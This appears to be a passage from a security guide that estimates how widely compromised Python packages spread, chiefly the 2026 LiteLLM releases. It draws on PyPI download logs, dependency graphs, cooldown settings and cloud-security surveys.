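Google charges by the amount of data a query reads. The first terabyte each month is free, but one of the guide's examples, a six-month count of Python versions, uses more than half of that. These costs have affected published statistics. *Top PyPI Packages*, a widely used monthly list by the developer hugovk, cut the period it covers from 29 days to 28, then 24, then 22, before returning to a full month in June 2025, according to its changelog. In *A surprising thing about PyPI's BigQuery data*, hugovk explains that cutting the number of packages instead would have saved nothing. A "monthly"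 figure based on 22 days is about 27% too low, and figures from before November 2024 leave out every installer except pip, so some apparent growth in a package's use comes only from changes in how downloads were counted.

Download totals from before 26 July 2018 are too low by a factor of about ten because a fault in Linehaul made it drop most records.

### Monthly downloads of the main packages

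Several websites summarise the log. Most of the figures below come from pepy.tech's *litellm*, *torch*, *transformers* and *pytorch-lightning* pages, which include CI traffic. The vLLM figure comes from PyPI Stats' *vllm* page, which leaves out downloads by known mirrors, the servers that keep copies of PyPI.

| Package | Downloads in a month | Date of the count |
|---|---|---|
| `transformers` | 149,601,624 | about June 2026 |
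| `litellm` | 114,012,798 | early December 2026 |
| `torch` | 61,422,659 | November 2026 |
| `pytorch-lightning` | 11,364,741 | about June 2026 |
| `vllm` | 3,157,266 | about December 2025, when 0.12.0 was the newest version |

The figure for `pytorch-lightning` does not show how far the April 2026 malware spread, because the malware was in `lightning`. The log lists the two as unrelated projects, so estimating the spread requires querying `lightning` by name.

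Adding up the rows would count many installations several times. vLLM requires both torch and transformers, so one new installation of vLLM can add a download to three rows. pepy.tech's charts also seem to double-count. Their "selected total" for torch is 370 million downloads over a quarter, twice the 185 million that the versions listed beneath it add up to. The chart appears to add the overall total to the subtotals for each major version.

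Torch downloads have also risen and fallen in ways that are hard to explain by changes in the number of users. ClickHouse's *torch* page showed 52 million downloads a month around May 2025. About a year later, pepy.tech showed 33 a second, or about 86 million a month. By November 2026 the rate had fallen to 22 a second, and PyTorch is unlikely to have lost a third of its users in five months.

One old version may account for part of the fall. In the quarter to about June, torch 1.10.2, released in January 2022, had 14.6 million downloads, more than version 2.6.0. By November it had dropped out of the eight most-downloaded versions, so it had at most 6.4 million in the later quarter. Updating or switching off a large automated job would produce that pattern, but the log alone isn't enough to confirm that this happened.

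Downloads also vary by day of the week. The *torch* page on PyPI Stats, a separate site with the same name, lists averages of 3.3 million downloads on Thursdays and 2.3 million on Saturdays, so an estimate for a compromise on a Saturday should not start from a weekday's traffic. The page also lists 57.1 million downloads for 30 days and 2.0 million for the quietest day. These two figures can't describe the same period, since 30 days at 2.0 million would total 60 million. Anyone who needs a figure for an investigation should query the log directly.

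LiteLLM's downloads have grown despite two compromises. PyPI put them at 15 to 20 million a week in March, and the December figure works out to 26.6 million a week. Much of this traffic is for old versions. Version 1.83.0, the clean replacement after the March attack, still had 7.5 million downloads in the quarter to early December, although it contains the database flaw that attackers were exploiting in the spring. Those downloads probably come from projects that pinned the version after the attack and never upgraded, but the log doesn't show how many projects did so or whether they run the vulnerable proxy.

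### How many people downloaded the bad LiteLLM releases

The day after the March attack, FutureSearch queried the log for 10:39 to 11:25 UTC and found 46,996 downloads of the two malicious versions.

| Version | Installer | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| 1.82.7 | all | 14,532 |
| 1.82.8 | pip | 23,142 |
| 1.82.8 | uv | 8,901 |
| 1.82.8 | all others | 421 |
| Both | all | 46,996 |

FutureSearch did not publish the 421; it is what remains of the 32,464 downloads of 1.82.8 after subtracting pip and uv.

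Version 1.82.7 was the newest release for 13 minutes and 1.82.8 for the remaining 33. If nearly all downloads of 1.82.7 happened while it was the newest, downloads ran at about 1,120 a minute in the first period and 980 in the second. These similar rates are consistent with a steady stream of installers requesting the latest version. No safe version reached 5,000 downloads in the same 46 minutes.

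FutureSearch's count is still too low, because the quarantine came at about 13:11, not 11:25. Over the full 2 hours 32 minutes, PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, two and a half times as many. The lower figure had already spread by then, and InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026), for example, reported "over 40 thousand downloads".

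Subtracting one count from the other leaves about 72,000 downloads for the last 106 minutes, or 680 a minute, compared with 1,020 a minute before that. Caches may explain some of the drop, because once a company's package server or a developer's laptop has a copy of a new file, later installs use that copy and PyPI doesn't record them. FutureSearch's public warning at 12:02 may also have prevented some downloads. PyPI may have counted downloads differently, in which case part of the drop isn't real.

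### Checking the count against normal traffic

Comparing 46,996 with LiteLLM's usual traffic is a simple way to test whether the number is plausible. The calculation converts daily or weekly downloads to a per-minute rate, multiplies that by 46, and gives the share of the total that the malicious versions made up. The share depends on the figure used for normal traffic. The midpoint of PyPI's range is 17.5 million downloads a week, while InfoQ gave roughly 3 million a day. The last row assumes a busier weekday.

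| Assumed normal traffic | Per minute | In 46 minutes | Share that was malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million a week | 1,740 | 80,000 | 59% |
| 3 million a day | 2,080 | 96,000 | 49% |
| 3.41 million a day | 2,370 | 109,000 | 43% |

All three shares are plausible. A share above 100% would have indicated an error or deliberate inflation of the count, and a share of 2% would have meant hardly anyone was fetching the latest version.

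The calculation assumes that downloads arrive evenly through the day, which they almost certainly don't. At 10:39 UTC it was late morning in western Europe, 6:39 in New York and the middle of the night in California. The 43% in the last row becomes 58% if traffic at that hour was a quarter below the daily average, and 35% if it was a quarter above. The query shown earlier avoids this problem because it also returns the safe versions downloaded in the same minutes, so the malicious share can be calculated without guessing how traffic varies with the time of day.

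PyPI made a similar calculation for the full window, using about 1,700 installs a minute, and concluded that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installs were unpinned and fetching the latest version. That is a reasonable estimate of the share of downloads, but it doesn't show what share of users had failed to pin LiteLLM, because projects that download more often count for more. A build machine that starts from nothing fifty times a day makes fifty downloads, while a developer who installed the package last month and kept it makes none.

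### Did the code run in 23,142 environments?

FutureSearch wrote that the 23,142 pip downloads of version 1.82.8 represented 23,142 environments in which the malware had run, reasoning that installing the package was enough to start the malware. This inference has problems at each step from download to execution.

A download doesn't always lead to an installation. Pip has a command that only saves the file, and security researchers fetch suspicious packages to read them. A FutureSearch engineer did so at 11:58, inside a container, taking care not to run anything. PyPI would have logged that download the same way it logged the victims' downloads.

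Installation alone didn't start the malware either. In 1.82.8, it started when a Python process was next launched. Most machines would have launched one soon, so excluding those that didn't would probably remove only a small part of the 23,142, mostly images that someone built and never ran. The condition was much stricter for the 14,532 downloads of 1.82.7, where the malware started only when the proxy server was imported.

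Each run of a CI job normally creates a new environment, so a pipeline that ran thirty times in the window could account for thirty environments. All thirty would usually hold the same credentials, so they count as one case for anyone deciding how many organisations to warn or how many keys to replace.

Other errors make 23,142 too low. The figure excludes downloads made by uv, although files installed by uv are just as dangerous once Python starts. It therefore leaves out the best-documented infection of the incident, the laptop in FutureSearch's transcript, which got the package through `uvx`, a part of uv. It also excludes all downloads after 11:25 and machines that received the package inside an image or from a company's own server.

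The figure 23,142 counts pip downloads of one version in the first part of the window. The number of infected environments could be higher or lower, because the count has errors of unmeasured size in both directions.

### Comparing downloads with the stolen data

In August 2026, security companies published analyses of data that the attackers had stolen in March, which could help check estimates based on downloads. CloudSEK reported about 434,000 captured files from more than 2,500 organisations. The Hacker News (2026) clarified that this figure counts captured files and thefts of data, not distinct pipelines, although some accounts, including one by Corgea (2026), described it as 434,000 pipelines. CloudSEK said one file corresponds roughly to one run of a job, but it had not removed duplicates.

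Most of this data can't be used to test the LiteLLM count. The thefts began with the Trivy compromise, five days before the malicious LiteLLM releases, and SOCRadar (2026) found that 95% of the affected organisations were already in the data before those releases appeared. The remaining 5% would be about 125 organisations, but this can't be taken as the number of LiteLLM victims, because organisations already hit through Trivy could also have installed LiteLLM, and some of the 125 may have lost their data by another route. At least one company, Mercor, has confirmed that the malicious LiteLLM versions affected it.

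The data gives a rough idea of how much repetition automated systems produce. There were 434,000 files for 2,500 organisations, or about 170 each. If each file is roughly one job run, the campaign averaged more than a hundred runs per organisation. This ratio can't be applied to LiteLLM's 119,000 downloads, because the malware in that release ran on laptops as readily as on CI machines, as GitGuardian (2026) pointed out, and the window was hours long instead of days. But the number of victims was probably far lower than 119,000.

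### What inflates the count and what hides machines

A download count can be far from the number of exposed machines. Suppose a small project tests its code on four versions of Python and three operating systems, and its developers push five changes during the exposure window. If nothing is cached, the log records 60 downloads, all for one project with one set of secrets. If a large company runs its own package server, that server might fetch the bad release once and pass it on to 200 laptops, but the log would record only one download.

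Mirrors are the best-known source of inflated download counts. Many automatically copy every new file from PyPI. In *liteLLM compromised?*, a discussion on Python's forum, one participant complained about news reports that a malicious package had been "downloaded over 600 times", because mirrors may account for much of such a count and sometimes fetch the same file repeatedly.

That objection is strong for an obscure package but much weaker for LiteLLM. The log's installer column normally identifies mirroring programs, so their downloads would be among the 421 downloads of version 1.82.8 made by neither pip nor uv, just over 1% of the total. Mirrors could account for most of 600 downloads of an unknown package, but not most of the 32,464 downloads of 1.82.8, unless a great many mirrors were logged as ordinary installers. Scripts that repeatedly download a package to make it look popular are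 harder to rule out because they can use pip, but nobody would have had much reason to run them on a malicious release that was a few minutes old.

Filtering out mirrors can also remove downloads made for real users. PyPI Stats excludes four programs, including Artifactory and devpi, which companies also use as internal package servers. In the invented example, the filter would delete the only row produced by the company's 200 laptops. According to PyPI Stats, mirrors probably hide users of popular packages and inflate the figures for unpopular ones, but the effect is difficult to quantify because mirrors don't report the downloads they serve back to PyPI.

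Caches also lower the count. Pip and uv keep downloaded files and reuse them, so a developer who creates ten environments on one laptop may appear only once in the public log. An organisation that examines its own machines can fill this gap, because its package server and caches hold records that PyPI never received. It can also use those records to identify which machine got the file.

PyPI's log misses even more use through container images, because the machines that start an image never contact PyPI. Ecosyste.ms' *pytorch-lightning* page lists 10.8 million PyPI downloads in the last month and 26.5 million Docker downloads, with no period given for the Docker figure. The two figures can't be compared directly, both because of the missing period and because an image download isn't a new user. They do show that many copies of the package reach machines without appearing in PyPI's log.

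### Why torch is especially hard to count

Torch has all of these problems, and many torch installations never involve PyPI. PyTorch distributes builds for particular graphics processors through its own index. Conda, another package system popular in scientific computing, has its own copies, which PyPI Stats leaves out because Conda doesn't publish records of individual downloads. On large clusters, torch often comes in a ready-made image from NVIDIA or another vendor.

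Around June 2026, transformers, which people commonly use with torch, had 150 million downloads a month, against roughly 86 million for torch. The gap may be partly due to builds that start from an image with torch already installed and add transformers with pip. These builds create a download record for transformers but none for torch. Transformers also has uses that don't require torch, such as preparing text, so the gap can't be used to estimate how many torch installations are missing from the records.

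If attackers compromised torch on PyPI, PyPI's download log would count downloads of the bad file reasonably well but would not reliably show what share of PyTorch users had received it. The log also doesn't cover downloads from PyTorch's own index, so it would not show a compromise there. In the torchtriton attack of 2022, PyTorch's index supplied the nightly build and PyPI supplied the fake dependency. A query for torchtriton between 25 and 30 December 2022 would therefore count the malicious downloads, including those by mirrors, but not the nightly users who escaped because they had installed PyTorch before the fake package appeared.

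## Dependency graphs: which packages rely on a library and which versions they accept

PyPI's download log shows how often a compromised release was downloaded, but not which package required it. Some people who received the compromised LiteLLM in March 2026 got it through other software that depended on it, like the engineer whose code editor started a plugin that required LiteLLM. A package's metadata normally lists its dependencies and the versions of each that it accepts. Anyone can use these lists to identify which packages would have accepted a compromised release, but not how many systems installed it.

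### Working back from a bad release

A dependency graph has a node for each package and an arrow for each dependency listed in the package's `requires_dist` metadata field. Tracing a compromise also requires version numbers, because usually only one or two releases of a package are compromised and many dependent packages have version rules that exclude them. Gao and colleagues used the metadata of 5.7 million package files to build a database that includes versions. They checked each rule against every published version of the dependency it named, and recorded 281 million pairs of compatible versions.

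To find the packages that a bad release could reach, an investigator follows the arrows backwards:

1. Put the bad release on a list.
2. Find every package whose rule, as it stood during the exposure window, accepted a release on the list. Use the version of that package that an installer would have picked at the time, normally the newest.
3. Add those packages to the list and repeat step 2 for the new entries.
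4. Stop when a round adds nothing.

The search always ends, even when packages depend on each other in a circle, because it never adds the same entry twice. Hu and colleagues counted 619 such circles among packages for language models.

Suppose an attacker publishes version 2.4.1 of an invented package, `gateway`, whose last good version was 2.3.0. Five other packages, each with only one version, rely on it directly or indirectly.

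| Package | What it requires | Does the search reach it? | Could an install during the window include 2.4.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `agentkit` | `gateway>=2.0` | yes, in round 1 | yes |
| `evalsuite` | `gateway>=2.0,<2.4` | no | no |
| `chatserver` | `agentkit` | yes, in round 2 | yes |
| `labtools` | `agentkit` and `evalsuite` | yes, in round 2 | no |
| `helpdesk` | `chatserver`, with a lock file that records `gateway` 2.3.0 | yes, in round 3 | not from the lock file |

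The search reaches four packages, but two are false alarms. The first is `labtools`. A Python environment holds only one version of `gateway`, so the installer has to choose one that both `agentkit` and `evalsuite` accept, and the newest such version is 2.3.0. The search misses this because it checks each arrow separately.

*PyPitfall* (Mahon, Hou and Yao, 2025) avoids this error by collecting the version rules along every path to a dependency and keeping only the versions that satisfy all of them. It calls an exposure guaranteed if every remaining version is vulnerable, and potential if only some are. The word "potential" suits ordinary vulnerabilities because installers prefer the newest version, which usually has the fix. In a compromise, the newest version is the malicious one, so a fresh install with a "potential" exposure would normally fetch the malware during the exposure window.

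The other false alarm is `helpdesk`, an application whose team installs it from a lock file. The lock file would not protect people who installed a published copy of `helpdesk` from PyPI, because their installers would follow the loose version rules and fetch 2.4.1. On npm, too, a published package can't pass its lock file on to the projects that use it (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, *Pinning Is Futile*, 2025).

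### LiteLLM's 2,337 dependents

After the March attack, FutureSearch ran the first round of this search for LiteLLM. Its *Have you been pwned?* reports that 2,337 packages listed LiteLLM as a dependency and that 2,054 of them (88%) accepted the compromised versions. The company used the version of each package that was newest at 11:25 UTC on 24 March, so rules that maintainers tightened afterwards do not affect these counts.

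| Rule for LiteLLM | Packages | Share | Accepted the bad versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 283 | 12% | yes |
| Lower limit only | 1,388 | 59% | yes |
| Upper limit above 1.82.x | 383 | 16% | yes |
| Upper limit that excludes 1.82.x | 74 | 3% | no |
| Exact pin to a safe version | 209 | 9% | no |

Of the 457 packages with an upper version limit, 383 had set it too high to protect them. A limit such as `<2.0` guards against the incompatible changes that developers expect in a new major version, but attackers can choose any version number, including one below the limit. Exact pins accounted for most of the protection.

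FutureSearch's statement that 88% of the dependents "would have resolved to a compromised version" is too strong, because some of them, like `labtools`, may have had another dependency with a stricter version rule. The count also leaves out packages that depend on LiteLLM only through another package, so FutureSearch expected the full number to be larger.

#### Why 88% is not a share of production systems

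The 88% figure gives every published package equal weight, whether it is an abandoned experiment with no users or a popular framework. It is also a poor guide to production systems. Most packages on PyPI are meant for other people to install, so their maintainers keep version requirements loose to let users combine them with other packages. A production system is usually a private application that no other package depends on, so its team can lock every version without inconveniencing anyone else. The figure also excludes operators who install the LiteLLM proxy by itself.

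PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs were fetching the latest version, about half of FutureSearch's figure. The two figures are compatible because PyPI counted downloads and FutureSearch counted packages. Neither measures the share of production systems that installed the malware, which could be 5% or 40% without contradicting either figure.

The downloads offer some evidence that lock files helped. During the 46 minutes that FutureSearch examined, uv accounted for a larger share of the downloads of safe versions, and pip for a larger share of the malicious ones. FutureSearch attributed this to uv's lock files. That is plausible, but uv users may also differ from pip users in other ways, and uv still downloaded the malicious version 1.82.8 thousands of times.

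### How large the graphs are

Gao and colleagues made the most detailed map of the packages built on PyTorch, but it uses PyPI metadata from 4 November 2021, when the index held 354,636 packages. They searched for packages that depended on any version of `torch`, then for packages that depended on those, and so on until they found no new ones. The resulting graph had 3,278 packages and 5,440 links. They did the same for TensorFlow, a rival framework, and found 2,567 packages and 3,232 links.

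Removing `torch` and its own links left 2,661 links. By subtraction, about 2,780 packages relied on `torch` directly and only about 500 solely through another package, so a one-round search from `torch` in late 2021 would have found 85% of its dependents. The remaining dependency chains were short. In the two more complex kinds of cluster that the researchers identified, which held 93% of the remaining packages, the longest chain averaged 2.3 to 2.4 links. TensorFlow's averages were similar, at 2.1 and 2.5.

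Only 429 of the 3,278 packages (13%) had any dependents. A compromise of one of the others could have harmed the people who installed it but would not have reached another package on PyPI. The graph includes every package that relied on `torch` in any version, including 201 that had since dropped the dependency.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover newer software, but they choose packages in different ways. Hu and colleagues used a keyword search, which found 10,354 packages on PyPI, with 26,492 links between them, and 3,132 packages on npm. They then grouped each package that relied on nothing else in the graph with all the packages that depended on it, directly or indirectly. This gave 2,571 groups. The median group had two packages and the largest had 5,205, more than a third of the whole graph. Compromising the base package could therefore affect one other package in a typical group, but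 thousands in a few groups. The longest chain in each group averaged 1.59 links, and the longest overall had nine.

`openai`, the client library for OpenAI's models, had the most direct dependents, with 1,891. Including indirect dependents, the total was about 2,485 packages.

Hu and colleagues also traced 180 known vulnerabilities through the graph. On average, a vulnerability affected 8 packages one step away, 142 at two steps and 238 at three. The medians were 3, 5 and 31, so vulnerabilities in a few heavily used packages account for most of the affected packages. For those heavily used packages, a one-round count like the one for LiteLLM could miss most of the dependents, even though it would have missed few of `torch`'s in 2021. The numbers are approximate because the researchers assumed the latest version whenever a package listed a dependency without specifying a version.

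Mahon and colleagues tried to cover all of PyPI. They used pip to resolve the dependencies of 616,266 packages without installing them, which took 17 days, and obtained usable results for 378,573. They checked these results against 67 known vulnerabilities. For 4,655 packages (1.2%), every permitted version of at least one dependency was vulnerable. Another 141,044 (37%) permitted both vulnerable and safe versions of a dependency. A longer list of vulnerabilities would have raised both numbers.

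All of these studies look at how far a problem in one package could spread, but an operator needs to know how many packages could introduce one. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled a reference system from 48 open-source projects with documented production use, covering everything from data collection to serving. The projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies, which led to 11,508 packages in total. The dependencies added nearly four lines of code for every line in the projects themselves. Few operators would run all 48 projects, so 11,508 is better read as an indication of scale than as a typical inventory. The packages came from six package systems, including npm and those for Go and Rust, so a search limited to PyPI would miss some of them.

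### What pins can and cannot do

In a system with thousands of packages, pinning only the few that a team chose itself leaves most of the dependency graph free to change. A simulation by He and colleagues examined how npm projects' dependencies would have changed over 12 months. In projects with 498 or more total dependencies, pinning only the direct ones did not reduce exposure to malicious updates and could even increase it. These projects made up about 26% of the GitHub repositories studied.

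The increase may not carry over to Python. He and colleagues attribute it to how npm resolves dependencies, and npm can install several versions of the same package side by side, whereas a Python environment has only one. If a Python project pins LiteLLM to a safe version, every other package in that environment has to use that version too. But in the earlier example, pinning `chatserver` would not have pinned `gateway`, two steps further up, whereas a lock file pins both.

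Published packages can't pass on a lock file, so He and colleagues tested coordinated pinning across packages instead. Pinning the dependencies of 100 carefully chosen npm packages reduced the average spread of a malicious update by nearly 30%. If npm let packages pass their full set of pinned versions downstream, the reduction could reach 75%. The same approach would be harder on PyPI, because two libraries that pinned different versions of the same dependency could not be installed together.

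### Waiting periods

In the example, a one-day cooldown, during which the installer skips a new release, would have kept `gateway` 2.4.1 out of `agentkit` and `chatserver` without anyone changing a version rule.

Python's main installers recently added options to ignore new releases. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, dates the feature in uv to December 2025. In January 2026, pip 26.0 added an option to ignore anything uploaded after a fixed date, and in April pip 26.1 allowed the cutoff to be set as a number of days before installation. The setting for a three-day delay is `--uploaded-prior-to P3D` in pip and `exclude-newer = "P3D"` in uv. Willison tested the pip option three days after releasing version 0.31 of his package, LLM. He requested a release at least four days old, and pip installed 0.30.

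#### How long is long enough?

Even a one-day wait before installing new releases would have been longer than the malicious versions of LiteLLM, Telnyx and Lightning stayed online in 2026. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) covers 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen publishing credentials, including the attacks on Ultralytics and LiteLLM. Half of the releases were online for 3.1 hours or less. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

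These proportions depend partly on how many versions each attacker published. The five releases that got past a one-day wait came from two attacks, both on npm packages, so the wait would have completely stopped 10 of the 12 attacks. William Woodruff, who popularised the idea in November 2025, found a somewhat lower share. Nesbitt reports that eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined had windows of under a week.

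Datadog Security Labs calculated that waiting 12 hours before installing new releases would have blocked two large npm attacks, but called this an aggressive minimum and gave one week as the usual advice. The compromised Ultralytics version 8.3.41 was available for 12 hours and 24 minutes, so a 12-hour wait would still have allowed installs during the last 24 minutes. Undiscovered attacks, which none of these samples include, may outlast any practical wait.

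#### Somebody has to install first

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that waiting to install new releases works only because other people don't wait. Those people install the bad release, suffer the theft and raise the alarm, which protects those who waited. The essay calls waiting unsustainable as a rule for everyone.

In carlana's thread about the essay, Woodruff accepted that waiting is free-riding, but said that people who wait rely on security companies that earn money by finding malware quickly, not on other users. He wrote that scanning companies, not victims, had detected the malware in Trivy and LiteLLM. In fact, the engineer with the crashed laptop was the first to report the LiteLLM malware, though a scanner did find the Lightning malware.

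The essay proposes that PyPI itself hold back each new release for a few days while scanners and volunteers examine it. Debian, a Linux distribution, already makes packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing version. A delay at PyPI would protect people who don't know about waiting periods, and it would also have applied to the plugin on the FutureSearch engineer's laptop.

Woodruff agreed that a queue would be the better design but thought it would be much harder to introduce, because PyPI's staff would have to decide which urgent releases could skip it. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, plus new versions of existing ones. Until something like a queue exists, PyPI recommends setting a waiting period for the whole machine, so it also applies to installs outside a project.

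#### Urgent fixes arrive late

A waiting period also delays security fixes. In spring 2026, while attackers were exploiting the database flaw in LiteLLM, an operator with a seven-day wait would have received the corrected version a week late.

The usual reply is to make exceptions for security fixes. With pip and uv, a user can set the wait to zero for a single command, and PyPI recommends running a vulnerability scanner to find out when this is needed. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, skips the wait automatically for security updates. Because these exceptions depend on public advisories, a fix released without one still arrives late. One participant in carlana's thread suggested that an attacker could spread false news of a vulnerability so that people skip the wait and install the malicious "fix".

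A wait with exceptions still seems better than no wait. He and colleagues point out that many vulnerabilities are hard to exploit, while a malicious update can do damage immediately. But an exception makes sense for a flaw that attackers are already using.

#### How many projects wait

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. Only 135 of them (9%) adopted the cooldown setting between its introduction in July 2025 and April 2026, and the most common wait was seven days. The researchers excluded one further repository whose four-day wait had no effect because its configuration used `default` instead of `default-days`.

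The share of projects that wait has probably risen a lot since then. In July 2026, as Willison noted, GitHub made Dependabot wait three days by default. This delays only updates that Dependabot proposes. If a developer or build script runs `pip install`, the wait doesn't apply unless someone has also set one in pip.

Conda, the package system many scientific PyTorch users rely on, still lacked the feature when Nesbitt last updated his list. Mamba, a faster replacement for the conda command, added it in August 2026.

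### What the graphs leave out

A package can appear in a dependency graph even if nobody ran its code, since programs may never import some of what they install. More serious errors involve dependency links that are missing or that applied only to some users.

Optional dependencies, which Python calls extras, make dependency graphs harder to interpret. For example, `pip install dice-ml` installs a tool for explaining models' decisions, and `pip install dice-ml[deeplearning]` adds the deep-learning libraries. A graph that treats extras as ordinary dependencies overstates how many users a bad release could reach, while one that ignores extras misses the users who chose to install them. In describing its method, FutureSearch doesn't explain which approach it took for LiteLLM. Extras are common in the PyTorch ecosystem because `torch` is so large. Gao and colleagues found stated reasons for 44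 of the packages that had dropped `torch`, and 13 of these had dropped it to make installation smaller.

Some packages use `torch` without listing it as a dependency. One package's developers removed it from the list because anyone working with PyTorch would probably have it already. The package still needs `torch`, but the dependency graph no longer shows this.

Searching source code for imports can recover such cases, but it also introduces errors. Gao and colleagues checked 100 packages from an earlier import-based map. For 27 of them, the code repository imported packages that the published version did not require, for instance because only test or example files used them. Neither method captures all the software that runs. Cesarano and Monperrus note that their graph omits GPU drivers, which a program loads only when it starts.

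Private code causes the largest gap. A company's internal services don't appear on PyPI, and neither do the internal libraries that may connect them to a public package. Only the company can run the same search on its repositories.

Rules also change, often within hours of an attack, as maintainers exclude the bad versions. A graph built a week later would show many of LiteLLM's dependents as safe even though they were exposed on the day. FutureSearch's online checker has this problem for packages outside its original data, because it falls back on their current rules. PyPI keeps the metadata of every release, so an investigator can reconstruct the rules that applied at the time by looking up the version of each dependent that the system had installed. FutureSearch tested only the newest version of each dependent, but a system running a year-old version would have followed that version's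 rule for LiteLLM, which may have been looser or stricter.

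## Deployed systems, public code and surveys: how many production systems use a library

Dependency graphs leave out private code, and most production systems are private. Some security companies can see some of this code because customers give them access to cloud accounts or source code. Their figures come closest to measuring production use, but they are published as percentages, and finding the denominator often takes some work.

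### Cloud-security scans

Cloud-security products connect to customers' accounts with providers such as Amazon or Microsoft and list what they find, including software packages. Wiz reported in *Three’s a Crowd* (2026), an article on the March attack, that 36% of cloud environments contained LiteLLM. In September, Wiz put the share at roughly a third, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Flaws Show Why AI Gateways Need Tier-1 Security* (2026). The September figure is too rounded to show whether use had changed.

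Wiz's article doesn't define "environment" or "present". An environment is probably something like a single cloud account, since Wiz's *The State of AI in the Cloud 2025* (2025) drew on hundreds of thousands of "public cloud accounts" and its *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) on hundreds of thousands of "cloud environments". But the 2026 edition reports that 81% of environments use managed AI services and that 81% of organisations do. Unless every organisation has exactly one environment, the two shares would match only by coincidence.

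The share of companies that have a library can differ greatly from the share of accounts that have it. Suppose 100 companies have ten accounts each, and LiteLLM is in 360 of the 1,000 accounts. As few as 36 companies might have it, if it is in all of their accounts, or all 100 might, if it is in three or four accounts at each. If the companies differed in size, the number could be below 36, because a few large companies could own most of the accounts.

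Wiz's summaries also need checking against the full report. Wiz writes on its web page for the 2026 edition that 90% of organisations run self-hosted models, but in the report 90% run self-hosted AI software and 63% run self-hosted models. SiliconANGLE's *Wiz finds AI has moved from tool to infrastructure* (2026) has the correct version.

Wiz compiled its 2026 adoption figures from an inventory of AI resources and from signs in each environment's configuration. If it counted LiteLLM the same way, "present" may include unused copies, such as one on a forgotten virtual machine. Wiz calls the 2026 figures lower bounds, which is reasonable for the environments it scanned, since any scanner misses some copies. But unused copies raise the count, so the share of environments that used LiteLLM in production could be below 36%.

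Some copies also come bundled in other companies' products. Wiz found that among organisations hosting their own AI models, at least 68% got some of them in third-party software and at least 18% got all of them that way. The latter group is about 11% of all the organisations (0.63 × 0.18), and their staff may not know that they host a model. These figures cover models, but a Python package inside a vendor's product is just as easy to overlook.

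Wiz's sample leaves out machines outside the cloud, such as laptops, company data centres and university clusters. The infected laptop that led to the discovery of the LiteLLM malware would not have appeared in it. The gap is probably larger for PyTorch, because many organisations train models on their own hardware.

#### PyTorch in production

The closest figure for PyTorch comes from Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026). Orca, another cloud-security company, examined the production environments of more than 1,200 customers in the second quarter of 2026. It found `torch` at 63.8% of "AI adopters" and `transformers` at 60.8%. These are percentages of organisations, so a company with one copy of `torch` counts the same as one with ten thousand.

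Orca based these figures only on organisations where it had seen at least one of the AI or machine-learning packages it tracks, so the share of all its customers with torch may be lower than 63.8%. Orca also reports that 51.5% of organisations had adopted AI to build their own applications. If those are the same organisations, about 33% of all Orca's customers had torch (0.515 × 0.638). If nearly every customer had at least one tracked package, the share was close to 64%.

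Orca's report also gives a lower figure for PyTorch, 42.5%. It comes from a table of packages with known vulnerabilities, so it should be the share of AI adopters that had a vulnerable copy. Another table, which ranks packages by the severity of their flaws, repeats the figure but labels it only "% of AI adopters". The 8.7% listed there for vLLM is easy to misread as the share of organisations using vLLM, but more organisations may have used it only in versions without a known flaw.

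Dividing the vulnerable share by the total share gives a rough idea of how many users had an old copy somewhere.

| Package | AI adopters that had it | AI adopters with a vulnerable copy | Vulnerable share of those that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 82.5% | 58.5% | 71% |
| `torch` | 63.8% | 42.5% | 67% |
| transformers | 60.8% | 42.7% | 70% |
| onnx | 55.3% | 31.8% | 58% |
| TensorFlow | 48.5% | 36.0% | 74% |

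Two-thirds of the organisations with torch had at least one copy with a known flaw. This is a security risk, but it also suggests that many deployed environments go a long time without an update, and an environment that nobody updates can't install a new malicious release. The same organisations may still build new test environments every day, and those could install one.

Orca's list of the ten most common AI packages ends with TensorFlow at 48.5% and doesn't include LiteLLM. Its absence doesn't reliably show that LiteLLM's share is below 48.5%, although Wiz's figure of 36% is consistent with this. The list also omits `langchain`, a toolkit for building applications on language models, even though Orca found vulnerable copies of it at 56.4% of AI adopters, which should have put it in the top ten. Orca may have grouped packages differently in its two tables.

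Wiz and Orca also disagree about whether one AI agent framework dominates. Orca found LangGraph, a framework for building AI agents, at over 25% of organisations, 8.5 times the share of its nearest rival, and described the market as consolidating around it. Wiz found a wide range of agent frameworks, with none dominant. The two companies have different customers and may detect different products, so either company's percentages could change considerably with another sample.

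Orca's data does not support its claim that a successful compromise of one of the most common packages "reaches the majority of AI-adopting organizations before defenders can respond". The data shows which organizations had the package, but only those that installed it again while a malicious release was available could have received that release.

### Inventories of company code

Composition-analysis firms list the open-source components in their customers' code, mainly to help customers check licences and known flaws. The Linux Foundation and Harvard have pooled these lists from several firms in a series of open-source usage censuses. The data comes from private applications, whose use of a library can't be seen in PyPI's metadata or by searching public code.

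The censuses rank libraries by how widely they appear. A ranking can help a funder decide which projects need support, but it doesn't give the share of companies that use a library, so it can't be used to estimate how many systems are exposed. The sample is also biased, since companies that pay for this kind of analysis are likely to be larger and more careful than average. Some of the code they submit may never run in production. A source code scan can also miss packages that come with a base image, which is how torch reaches many clusters.

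### Public code

Two days after the March attack, the code-search company Sourcegraph looked for LiteLLM in the public repositories it indexes. It searched five kinds of dependency file for projects pinned to the malicious versions (`litellm==1.82.7` or `litellm==1.82.8`) and found none. It did find projects whose version rules would have accepted those versions.

| Project | Rule for LiteLLM | Accepted the bad versions? |
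|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's GraphRAG | `litellm==1.82.6` | no |
| DataHub | `litellm==1.80.5` | no |
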